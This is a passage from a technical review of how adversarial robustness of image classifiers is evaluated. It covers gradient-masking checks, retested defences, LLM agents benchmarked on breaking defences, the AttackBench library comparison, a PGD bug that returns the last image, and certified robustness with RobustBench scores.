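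The 1% threshold is deliberately strict because missing a flawed test is worse than a false alarm. But in a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so the indicator fires whenever the attack makes any progress.

### Seven defences tested again

Pintor and colleagues repeated the original tests of seven defences, then applied their repairs. They used 100 images per model and an L∞ budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy and includes APGD with two losses for comparison:

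| Defence | Original attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation (MNIST) | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Diverse ensemble | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector based on nearby predictions | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
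| Deep neural rejection | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

With 100 images, a measured 9% could easily reflect a true figure from 5% to 16%, but the drops are far larger than this uncertainty.

Defensive distillation trains a network whose outputs saturate, so the gradients were zero, which triggered the first indicator. Attacking the logits directly fixed the problem, and no other change was needed.

The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest outputs of each layer. A tiny change to the image can change which outputs are kept, making the loss jump. The repaired attack averaged gradients over 2,000 shifted copies of the image at every step, ran for more steps and kept the best image it found. Even at the original 50 steps, this would take 100,000 gradient calculations per image. The loss was still improving on some images when the attack ended, so the 9% accuracy is probably also too high.

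Breaking the ensemble required no new attack method. Its developers had tested it with ten PGD steps of 0.003, which together could change a pixel value by at most 0.03, slightly less than the perturbation budget. With 100 steps, the ensemble's robust accuracy fell from 48% to zero.

The original test of the JPEG compression defense ran DeepFool on the network without the compression step, then passed the altered images to the defended model. Like other minimum-norm attacks, DeepFool produces images that transfer poorly to other models. Pintor and colleagues made the defense harder to attack by adding an output layer designed to mislead attackers. Using PGD instead of DeepFool, with BPDA applied to both the compression and the output layer, reduced accuracy to 1%.

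The original evaluations of the two detection-based defences used PGD without normalising the gradient, so the steps were tiny. One of these defences, deep neural rejection, adds a "rejected" class to the output, and the search also got trapped in that class. The repaired attack included an objective that avoided it.

The APGD columns show why relying on a single loss is risky. DLR succeeded on the distilled network, where cross-entropy failed, but was much weaker than cross-entropy on both detectors. Far from its training data, the deep neural rejection model gives almost equal scores to all classes, so DLR's denominator is close to zero and the loss saturates.

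### When no indicator fires

No indicator fired for the two control models, an ordinary network with a robust accuracy of 0% and an adversarially trained one with 48%. This is the expected result, but it doesn't prove that the 48% figure is correct. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can show that known bugs are absent but not that a program has no bugs at all.

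Each indicator also misses some failures. The convergence check did not flag the distilled network, because an attack that can't move looks fully converged. The gradient check only flags gradients that are exactly zero, so a nonzero gradient passes even if its direction doesn't help the attack. An attack can pass the unconstrained test by finding a misclassified image far from the original, which is much easier than finding one within the budget.

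False alarms are possible too. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD without a perturbation budget on six published robust models, five of them from RobustBench. It failed on two to ten of the ten images for each model, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. Later work hasn't supported that conclusion for most models of this kind, since stronger attacks by Xie and colleagues barely lowered the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack.

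### Agents that write the attack

Yao and colleagues automated part of the adaptation in 2021 with a program that searches over attacks, settings and loss functions. According to Pintor and colleagues, it beat AutoAttack by some margin but needed much more computation. The search can only combine existing components. Replacing an unfamiliar non-differentiable step requires reading the defence's code, and AutoAdvExBench tests whether agents built on large language models can do that.

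Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark by narrowing 612,495 papers to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of work. They ended up with 51 implementations from 46 papers and added 24 from a Google self-study course, which contains real defences rewritten to be easy to analyse. The agent receives the code, a working forward pass, a budget and 1,000 images, and has to return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half of that on the unaltered ones.

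General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this many of the 51 real implementations passed each stage:

| Stage | Passed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image | 31 |
| Make the model differentiable | 22 |
| Fool it with FGSM | 13 |
| Fool it with PGD | 11 |

In one failed case, the agent wrapped a non-differentiable step and wrote a replacement gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. This followed the form of BPDA, but the gradient had nothing to do with the model under attack. When masking kept PGD from making progress, the agent never found the right fix. None of the models tested broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, mostly because they kept calling functions that don't exist in that version.

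The final version of the paper, which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues published in July 2025, has the latest results:

| Agent | Course exercises | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Opus 4 barely beat the older model on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences, so skill on tidy code does not reliably predict skill on research code. These results are well over a year old, and coding agents have improved enormously since, so current ones would probably break many more of the 51 real defences.

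### Reinforcement learning as a defence

In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (June 2026), Zou, Zhao and colleagues argue that training classifiers with reinforcement learning makes gradient attacks fail. Ordinary training shows the network the correct label. In their version, the network guesses a label, half the time completely at random, and training makes correct guesses more likely. They argue that this noisy process leaves the network with smaller gradients that keep changing direction.

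The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a six-layer network. The models in the last two columns also had adversarial training.

| Attack | Ordinary | RL | Ordinary + adversarial | RL + adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 7 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, L∞, ε = 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
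| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Transfer from the ordinary model | – | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

RL alone has a large advantage only under L2 PGD, and the paper's own figures show that this attack was failing. A perturbation that changes each value by at most 16/255 has an L2 length of at most 3.48, so any image on which the L∞ attack succeeds at 16/255 has an adversarial example within an L2 budget of 3.5. At 16/255, the L∞ attack reduced the RL model's accuracy to 4.2%, but L2 PGD with a budget of 3.5 reduced it only to 65.5%, which means L2 PGD missed adversarial examples for about six images in ten.

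Zou and colleagues agree that RL makes adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. They attribute the gap between the norms to the fact that L∞ steps use only the gradient's sign and ignore its magnitude, but the gradient's changing direction is a better explanation. Their L2 steps divide the gradient by its length, so small gradients don't shorten those steps either. Under attack, consecutive gradients of the RL model pointed in slightly opposite directions on average, with a cosine of about −0.2, compared with 0.8 for the ordinary model. PGD showed the same pattern in the one-pixel example when its fixed step kept jumping over the point of highest loss. The L2 attack used a fixed step of 0.3, so a shorter or shrinking step would be an obvious thing to try.

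The evidence for combining RL and adversarial training is stronger, because the combination keeps its lead under every attack in the table, but there are still signs of gradient masking. Images made on the ordinary adversarially trained model cut the combined model's accuracy to 22.6%, less than half of what direct L2 PGD left. Square Attack also reduced accuracy to three points below the 35.4% left by AutoAttack's gradient-based parts. That gap is more than enough to trigger AutoAttack's warning, although the other three models also have gaps of about two points.

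The study therefore included a gradient-free attack and transfer attacks, but no adaptive attack. The paper describes AutoAttack as adaptive, but AutoAttack adjusts only its step size to the model and keeps the same method. Zou and colleagues list attacks designed for RL-trained models as future work. The study also uses a weak baseline, a small network adversarially trained with single FGSM steps of 3/255. The adversarially trained control in Pintor and colleagues' tests kept 48% accuracy under perturbations of 8/255.

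### Auto-ART's screen for masking

Talluri's Auto-ART, released in April 2026, is a testing framework that looks for gradient masking before it runs any expensive attacks. It combines three signals and flags a model if at least two of them exceed their thresholds:

- the average L2 length of the input gradient is more than 0.1,
- the results of white-box and black-box attacks differ by more than 0.15, or
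- the gradient's sensitivity to noise is more than 0.1.

Comparing white-box with black-box attacks is sound, but the gradient-length signal, as the paper defines it, gives the wrong result for the most familiar kind of masking. A distilled network with zero gradients would score zero and pass, while an ordinary network can fail. The undefended six-layer model in Zou and colleagues' study had an average gradient length of 2.16, more than twenty times the threshold, yet L∞ PGD fooled it easily.

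On ten RobustBench models, the gradient-length signal flagged the two with the lowest robust accuracy. Talluri takes this as a sign of unreliable gradients. But a loss that changes quickly with the pixels also makes a model easier to attack, so the signal may only reflect low robustness.

Talluri reports that the screen detected 92% of set-ups known to mask gradients, or about 11 of 12. Talluri chose the gradient-length threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 set-ups, so the figure doesn't show how well the screen would work on new ones. The abstract instead describes the 92% as the share of flagged set-ups that really mask gradients, which would measure false alarms rather than missed cases. Talluri tested only CIFAR-10 models and acknowledges that the thresholds may need recalibrating for other data, models and budgets.

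## Why the same attack gives different results in different libraries

Even when a model's gradients are sound, the attack's code can make the model look more robust than it is. Two libraries' implementations of the same attack may produce very different results. The broadest comparison is AttackBench, which covers 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attack developers' own code.

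### How AttackBench runs an attack

Cinà and colleagues presented the benchmark at AAAI in 2025. It includes implementations from Foolbox, CleverHans, ART, Torchattacks, Adversarial Library and DeepRobust, another PyTorch library. They counted an attack separately for each source and norm, which gave 6 implementations for L0, 21 for L1, 42 for L2 and 33 for L∞. They ran untargeted attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models, including one undefended model for each dataset. On ImageNet, they left out some implementations that had performed badly on CIFAR-10.

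Each implementation runs with its default settings and can use at most 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward and backward passes. An attack that makes one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an image reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack keeps running but makes no progress. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example the attack finds, regardless of what the attack returns.

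A minimum-norm attack needs only one run, but for a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, the benchmark has to search for the smallest ε that works on each image. According to the extended version of Cinà and colleagues' paper, the search starts at 1/255 for L∞, 1 for L2, 10 for L1 and 100 for L0. It halves ε after a success and doubles it after a failure until it has an upper and a lower limit, then bisects between them. The search uses ten runs, so each gets about 200 passes, or 100 steps.

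### The optimality score

AttackBench scores an implementation by the area under its curve of robust accuracy against ε. For comparison, it builds a "best" curve from the smallest perturbation that any implementation found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, ρ the model's accuracy on unaltered images, and A the area under a curve from 0 to ε₀. The score on one model is

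score = (ρε₀ − A_attack) / (ρε₀ − A_best)

An attack that matches the best result on every image scores 1, and one that finds no adversarial example within ε₀ scores 0. The overall score is the average over the models. The conference paper's formula has ρ(ε₀) where the extended version has ρ. If ρ(ε₀) is read literally, it is zero for the best curve, so the extended version's formula is the one to use.

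Suppose there are five images, one of which the model misclassifies from the start, with these L∞ distances in grey levels:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all implementations | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Attack being scored | 0 | 2 | 5 | 7 | none found |

Here ε₀ = 8 and ρ = 0.8, so ρε₀ = 6.4. The area under the best curve is (0 + 2 + 4 + 6 + 8)/5 = 4.0. For the attack it is (0 + 2 + 5 + 7 + 8)/5 = 4.4, because a failure counts as ε₀. The score is (6.4 − 4.4)/(6.4 − 4.0), or 83%.

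Failing on the fifth image didn't lower the attack's score, since that image's best distance is ε₀. The hardest image also sets the scale for the others. If its best distance were 80 instead of 8, the attack would score 99% with the same results on the other four. Cinà and colleagues intended the score to penalise errors less on more robust models, but this makes it better suited to comparing implementations on one model than to judging how far an attack is from perfect. Even a score of 100%, which none of the attacks reached, would mean only that no other implementation in the pool did better.

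### Restarts and wasted passes

The table gives average scores on the CIFAR-10 models and the share of images for which the attack found an adversarial example of any size. EAD is the elastic-net attack, which is related to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

| Attack | Source | Success at any size | Score | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1 | original | 100% | 90.9% | 775 | 755 |
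| APGD, L1 | ART | 98.8% | 25.6% | 822 | 354 |
| APGD, L∞ | original | 100% | 97.5% | 775 | 755 |
| APGD, L∞ | ART | 94.5% | 77.5% | 1,037 | 504 |
| EAD, L1 | Foolbox | 100% | 70.0% | 923 | 923 |
| EAD, L1 | ART | 85.2% | 53.3% | 334 | 1,665 |

Cinà and colleagues attribute the gap in APGD's results to the number of random starts, which is five by default in ART and one in the original code. Five starts at 200 passes each can use 1,000 passes on a single value of ε, so the limit may allow the search to test only two values instead of ten. Once the limit is reached, the wrapper no longer returns useful outputs, and the search never tests smaller values of ε.

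This fits the L1 figures well. The search starts at 10, but the robustness curves end at an L1 size of about 7 on the undefended CIFAR-10 model and below 2 on one of the defended models. An attack that has tried only 10 and 5 will have found adversarial examples for almost every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary. Under L∞ the search starts at 1/255, which is closer to the size needed for most of the models, and ART loses only 20 points.

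Restarts probably don't explain the whole gap. The 90.9% is for the special L1 version of APGD, while ART's result is for plain APGD. The extended paper shows both versions on two CIFAR-10 models, and the L1 version scored 3 and 16 points higher. ART's code also makes more than two forward passes for every backward pass, so it takes about half as many gradient steps. It used fewer than 1,200 passes per image on average, so many images never reached the limit.

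ART's version of EAD has the opposite imbalance, with five backward passes for every forward pass. It used the full allowance but took only about a third as many steps as Foolbox's version. The versions of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack that compute two logits' gradients separately are less affected. They use three passes per step, so 2,000 passes give them 666 steps instead of 1,000.

These extra passes would take more time for a user who sets the number of steps directly, but they would not reduce accuracy. Five random starts could even help at a fixed ε, though they can also be pointless. In SecML-Torch's tutorial *Restarts and Ensembles*, a single PGD run already reduces robust accuracy to 0%, so further runs cannot lower it.

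### The gap on ImageNet

The difference is even stranger for APGD on ImageNet. Adversarial Library's version scores 97% under L∞ and 95.9% under L2, but the original code, written by the attack's developers, scores 39.1% and 36.2%. Cinà and colleagues observe that the original used the cross-entropy loss, while Adversarial Library uses DLR by default.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), a later summary, names the choice of loss and the number of restarts as typical causes of such gaps. But the loss is a doubtful explanation for this gap, because the same two versions have similar scores on CIFAR-10 under L2 and L∞, and on ImageNet under L1. The ImageNet models are also an ordinary network and three adversarially trained ones, and cross-entropy is not known to collapse on models of these kinds. Running both versions with the same loss would show whether the loss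 causes the gap.

The search for ε may contribute to the different results. It needs a separate budget for each image in a batch, and among the libraries tested, only Adversarial Library's fixed-budget attacks accept per-image budgets. The benchmark has to work around this restriction in the other libraries, which could also explain some large differences in speed. On ImageNet under L∞, Foolbox's BIM and Adversarial Library's APGD both used 1,990 passes per image, but BIM took 1,294 seconds and APGD took 334.

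### Crashes and impossible results

Some implementations can fail before finishing. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes unless every image in the batch has a misclassified starting point. Torchattacks' DeepFool fails on a batch that contains a label equal to the number of classes, because it looks up a class that doesn't exist. Foolbox's L0 version of FMN can crash during projection.

Failures that produce a plausible number are more dangerous than crashes, because they can make a model look robust. The previous section's test without a limit on ε can catch some of them, since a working attack should then succeed on almost every image. Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack succeeded on only 38.3% of CIFAR-10 images under L2. It averaged 624 forward passes and 36 backward passes, so it probably used most of its computation to find a starting image or reach the boundary and hardly searched after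 that.

### Returning the last image

In 2022, Pintor and colleagues found an error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks. The code returned the image from the final step, even when the model classified that image correctly and had misclassified an earlier one.

The one-pixel model from the section on PGD, with a margin of 0.010 − t + 20t² for a shift of t, shows how this happens. With ε = 0.04 and steps of 0.02, the attack overshoots and returns again and again:

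| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Margin | 0.010 | −0.002 | 0.002 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

The model misclassifies the image whenever the margin is negative. A run with an odd number of steps ends on an adversarial example, and a run with an even number ends on a correctly classified image. A ten-step run therefore reports a failure, even though it finds an adversarial example five times.

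The repair is to keep the best image found so far:

```
best = none
repeat T times:
    logits = model(x')
    L = loss(logits, y)
    if the label is wrong and L is the highest so far:
        best = x'
    x' = next image, after step, projection and clipping
check the final x' in the same way
return best, or the final x' if nothing succeeded
```

In a batch, the code has to do this for each image separately. The attack already computes the logits at every step, so the only extra computation is one forward pass to check the final image. Instead of changing the library, a user can put the same bookkeeping in a wrapper around the model, as AttackBench does.

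When AutoAttack fails, it returns the unaltered image. This is harmless when the tester attacks the target directly. In a transfer attack, however, an altered image that narrowly fails to fool the surrogate might still fool the target, and AutoAttack discards it. Pintor and colleagues note that this has led to flawed evaluations.

The error matters most on models whose loss changes erratically. The original test of the k-winners-take-all defence measured 67% robust accuracy, but the attack had found and then lost an adversarial example for 23% of the images. Saving those examples alone would have lowered the figure to about 44%. The share of lost examples was 33% for the defence that randomly transforms its input, although some of those successes may have been luck, since that model's answer can change from one run to the next. The error made no difference on the ordinary network or the adversarially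 trained one.

The SecML-Torch tutorial *Defeating Noisy Gradients* compares two implementations of PGD on a k-winners-take-all network, using five CIFAR-10 images, the same ε, step size and number of steps, and no random start. With Foolbox's PGD, the model classifies all five images correctly. SecML-Torch's own PGD, which keeps the best image, fools the model on two. When it also averages the gradient over 300 nearby points, it fools the model on four. Five images are far too few to measure the size of the effect, and on such a rough loss, tiny numerical differences could send the two versions along different paths.

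### Which versions still do it

Pintor and colleagues listed the affected releases as CleverHans 4.0.0, ART 1.11.0, Foolbox 3.3.3 and Torchattacks 3.2.6. The code in Torchattacks' current online documentation still returns the last image. The older TensorFlow version of PGD in CleverHans also passes only the latest image from one step to the next.

Foolbox has since advanced only to version 3.3.4, and the SecML-Torch tutorial suggests that Foolbox's PGD still behaves this way. This also affects anyone who uses the default PGD backend in SecML-Torch 1.1.1. ART's current behavior is less certain because release 1.20.1 is much newer than the one Pintor and colleagues examined.

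Users of any library can test for the error with a wrapper that records which images the model misclassifies at any point during the attack. If the number of these images is higher than the number of adversarial examples the attack returns, the code is discarding successes.

ARES, another robustness library, makes the behaviour a setting. Its PGD attack has an option called `use_best`, which is off by default.

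### Bugs and defensible defaults

An implementation has a bug if it does something that no user could want or that contradicts its own description. The crashes are bugs by this definition, and so is a random start that always brightens every pixel. Ecosyste.ms lists two open reports of this kind for Torchattacks, one about the random start of PGD under L2 and one about FAB under L1.

Other differences are choices that suit one purpose but not another. Five restarts make sense when testing a single ε but are wasteful when searching over many. The cross-entropy and DLR losses each fail on some models. Another such choice is whether to normalise the gradient in PGD, which was debated in the GitHub thread on CleverHans.

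Returning the last image follows the usual description of PGD and does little harm in adversarial training, where the aim is to produce images with a high loss and nobody counts successes. In a robustness test, however, it is an error, because the test is meant to determine whether an adversarial example exists, and returning the last image can discard one the attack has already found.

Defaults can also change between versions of one library. In early releases of Foolbox, the iterative attack that its documentation also called PGD searched by default for the smallest successful perturbation. This search used the user's ε only as a starting value and then adjusted it. Another option, also on by default, stopped each run at the first success. In current Foolbox, PGD treats ε as a fixed limit and runs all its steps. Two papers that report "Foolbox PGD with ε = 8/255" may therefore describe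 attacks that solve different optimisation problems.

A library that calls another library's code adds its own defaults. According to *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.advlib_attacks.advlib_pgd*, SecML-Torch's wrapper for Adversarial Library's PGD defaults to one start and the cross-entropy loss.

### Whether a shared limit is fair

AttackBench's limit of 2,000 passes puts the Carlini-Wagner attack at a disadvantage, because the attack was designed for long runs. Most implementations take 10,000 steps by default for each of several weights, so Cinà and colleagues had to shorten the runs to fit the whole search within the limit. A low score under those conditions is weak evidence of how well the attack performs when it runs for as long as its developers intended.

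PGD may suffer too, because AttackBench allows about 100 steps for each ε, whereas *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* describes thousands of iterations per image as current best practice. The paper also suggests that many of those iterations are wasted, because PGD under L∞ can fall into a cycle, as in the one-pixel example. Once it returns to an earlier image, every later step repeats an old one. The paper's method stops when it detects a cycle and gives exactly the same estimate of robustness.

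Each APGD run has 100 steps, as in AutoAttack. DDN, FMN and σ-zero each run once for about 1,000 steps, a common length in papers on minimum-norm attacks. The highest-ranked attacks are also the ones whose usual settings fit the limit.

Default step sizes cause a similar problem. Foolbox scales its step with ε, but ART's PGD has a fixed default step of 0.1, and AttackBench varies ε over a wide range. ART's PGD is among the seven best L∞ implementations on two CIFAR-10 models whose robustness curves extend to ε of 0.3 or more, but not on two others whose curves end at about 0.014 and 0.004. A step too coarse for small values of ε could explain this, but so could other differences.

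The limit that Cinà and colleagues set is reasonable, because without it an attack can win by using more computation. Papers that introduce new attacks have often compared methods that use very different amounts of computation. Cinà and colleagues also argue that 1,000 steps are enough for most attacks to converge. Using default settings keeps the benchmark's developers from tuning some attacks more carefully than others, and many users will run the attacks with those settings.

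The ranking therefore shows which code finds the smallest perturbations as shipped, within 2,000 passes. A researcher who wants the strongest possible test of one model would learn more from scores at several limits and with tuned settings. The benchmark is also too generous to implementations that return the last image rather than the best one. Its wrapper saves the best image, so the ranking doesn't penalize them, but someone who calls the same code directly gets the last image, even if an earlier one was better.

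### What a report needs to state

"PGD, ε = 8/255" leaves out most of what determines the result. To let someone else repeat a test, a report should state the following:

| Setting | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Library, exact version or commit, and framework version | "Foolbox PGD" has meant two different attacks |
| Variant of the attack and loss function | APGD may be the plain or the L1 version, with cross-entropy or DLR |
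| Norm, ε, pixel range and normalisation | the same ε can allow a quarter of the intended change |
| Number of steps, step size and any schedule | the steps may be too small to reach the edge of the budget, or too large to settle |
| Starting point, number of restarts and random seed | ART's PGD starts from the original image by default, Torchattacks' from a random one |
| Which image the attack returns | a success during the run may count as a failure |
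| Source of the labels, and how the report counts images misclassified from the start | existing errors can look like robustness or like successful attacks |
| Any limit on passes, and the number used | restarts or inefficient code may have ended the search early |
| The test images | a different subset can change the result by several points |

The code that ran is the safest source for values such as ε and the number of steps. The text of the *Defeating Noisy Gradients* tutorial describes an attack with ε = 0.03 and 50 steps, but the code beneath it uses 8/255 (about 0.031) and 100 steps.

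The number of passes is easy to record. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Adversarial Library* page, the library's `run_attack` function measures an attack's resource use as it runs, including its running time. Running time alone is hard to compare because it depends on the hardware.

For each test image, AttackBench stores a SHA-512 hash, a short code computed from the image's contents. Researchers can use the hashes to confirm that they have the same images, so the benchmark doesn't have to redistribute pictures whose licences may forbid it. Changing a single pixel value changes the hash, so a mismatch can also mean that two groups prepared the same photographs differently.

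## What a robust accuracy figure measures

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of the tested images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on this figure. Each adversarial example proves that the model fails on an image, but when an attack fails, a better search might still have succeeded.

### A test on 1,000 images

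Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before an attack and 600 after it. A separate method proves that 450 of those 600 have no adversarial example within the budget.

| Images | What the tester knows |
|---|---|
| 100 | the model was wrong before the attack |
| 300 | the attack found an adversarial example |
| 150 | the attack failed, but there is no proof |
| 450 | no adversarial example exists |

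The true robust accuracy on these images lies between 45% and 60%. The gap comes from 150 images on which the attack failed but the model has not been proven robust. A stronger attack could lower the upper bound by succeeding on some of these images, and a better proof could raise the lower bound by covering some of them. The attack's success rate on images that the model originally classified correctly is 300/900, or 33%. If the tester also counted the 100 original errors as successes, the rate would be 400/1,000, or 40%.

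These figures describe 1,000 particular images. For new images from the same source, the measured 60% has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000) = 0.0155

or about 1.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 57% to 63%. The certified 45% has nearly the same error, so the true figure for new images could be anywhere from about 42% to 63%. Testing 10,000 images would cut the standard error to 0.5 points, but it would do nothing to close the gap between the attack and the proof.

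Testing on a subset of images can change the accuracy figure slightly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested models on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, a quarter of the test set, and reported accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the published ones. With a sample that size, the difference could easily be chance.

### Proofs from interval bounds

Certified robustness is the share of images for which a proof guarantees the correct label under every perturbation within the budget. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because a proof can fail even when no adversarial example exists.

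Interval bounds are the simplest kind of proof. The software starts with the range each pixel value can take and computes a range for every value the network computes, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For an activation function that never decreases, it applies the function to both ends of the range. If the correct class's lowest possible margin over every wrong class is positive, no permitted perturbation can change the label.

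For the three-pixel model with ε = 0.03, the lowest possible margin is

2(0.47) − 0.23 − 4(1.00) + 3.31 = 0.02

so the model is certifiably robust on this image. The bound is exact because the model is linear. In a deeper network, interval bounds ignore the fact that hidden units depend on the same pixels. Suppose two units both compute 0.5 + t, where t is the shift of one pixel, and the margin is the first unit minus the second plus 0.05. The margin is always 0.05. But if t can range from −0.04 to 0.04, each unit ranges from 0.46 to 0.54, and the interval bound on the margin is 0.46 − 0.54 + 0.05 = −0.03. The proof fails, although no attack could succeed.

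This slack grows from layer to layer, which makes the bounds useless for most ordinary deep networks. Developers can include the bounds in training so that the network learns weights that keep them tight, but this lowers accuracy. One such network in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking has a certified accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 40 of the 10,000 test images. However, it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

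### Proofs from random noise

Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size because it treats the network as a black box. It builds a new classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label. Shifting the image slightly shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the share of copies with each label can't change much. If the top class has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier's label stays the same for every perturbation with an L2 length below

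R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, a p of 0.90 guarantees a radius of 0.32 and a p of 0.99 a radius of 0.58.

The tester can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee comes with a confidence level. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 0.6. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the original network, which may still be easy to fool. The method works much better for L2 than for L∞. An L∞ perturbation of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 length of 1.74, and certifying a radius that large with σ = 0.25 would take trillions of noisy copies per image.

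Croce and colleagues base their RobustBench leaderboard on attacks because certified figures often fall far below a model's true robustness, especially if its training didn't include the certification method. Calculating a model's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

### RobustBench's rules and current scores

The leaderboard excludes the three kinds of model that AutoAttack may not test reliably, with some leniency for defences that come with a proof. Entrants must describe their method in a public paper and share the model's weights, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. They mark entries without weights as unverified and may remove them later.

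Anyone can submit a stronger attack, and the ranking uses the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced. For example, MeanSparse, an operation added to a trained network, raised the leading CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to the operation cut it to 73.10%, below that of the unmodified model. On another network, MeanSparse raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adapted attack cut it to 68.94%.

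The table shows the leaders in spring 2026, according to Croce and colleagues, and the higher results that two other groups have published.

| Test | Leader and year | Before attack | Robust accuracy | Higher result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | WideResNet, 2023 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 86.06% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | WideResNet, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.07% |
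| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | Swin-L, 2023 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 71.0% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, from June 2026, lists the same L∞ leader for CIFAR-10. The three higher CIFAR results come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, which Wu, Song and colleagues presented at AAAI in 2025. The ImageNet result comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained AdvXL, a billion-parameter model, on more than a billion images. Both groups used AutoAttack at the same budgets. Their models are ordinary transformers without an added defence like MeanSparse, so there is no particular reason to distrust the figures. The leaderboard reliably records its entries but no longer shows the best results, and on ImageNet it is 11 points behind.

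Small differences between entries mean little. The second-placed ImageNet model scored 59.56%, 0.12 percentage points behind the leader, which is a difference of six images on a 5,000-image test. If the two models gave different results on just 100 images, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about ten images.

### What adversarial training contributes

Every leader in the table owes its robustness to adversarial training, which puts an attack inside the training loop:

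minimise over the weights: the average over images of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

For each batch, the software runs a short PGD attack on the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading CIFAR-10 model using ten PGD steps of 2/255. They estimate that each such iteration takes nine times as much computation as an iteration of ordinary training.

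A standard WideResNet in the CIFAR-10 ranking is 94.78% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under AutoAttack. Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, published in 2018, is 44.04% accurate under the same attack. Much of the progress since then has come from more training data, nearly all of it synthetic. Wu and colleagues trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated CIFAR-10 images. Its robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack was 56.85% with real images alone, 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one, and 73.56% with generated images alone.

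Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with published results for ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. On average, the robust models were 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 under the L∞ budget, 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half of the comparisons used a similar architecture because no result existed for the exact one. Using only exact matches reduced the CIFAR-100 gap to 14 points.

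These averages include many old models. The current CIFAR-10 leader is only about one percentage point less accurate than the standard WideResNet on the leaderboard, although the WideResNet is smaller and was trained without synthetic data. Bunzel's best ordinary CIFAR-10 model reaches 99.5%.

### Would more scale solve the problem?

Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss. With perfect synthetic data it is

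loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E

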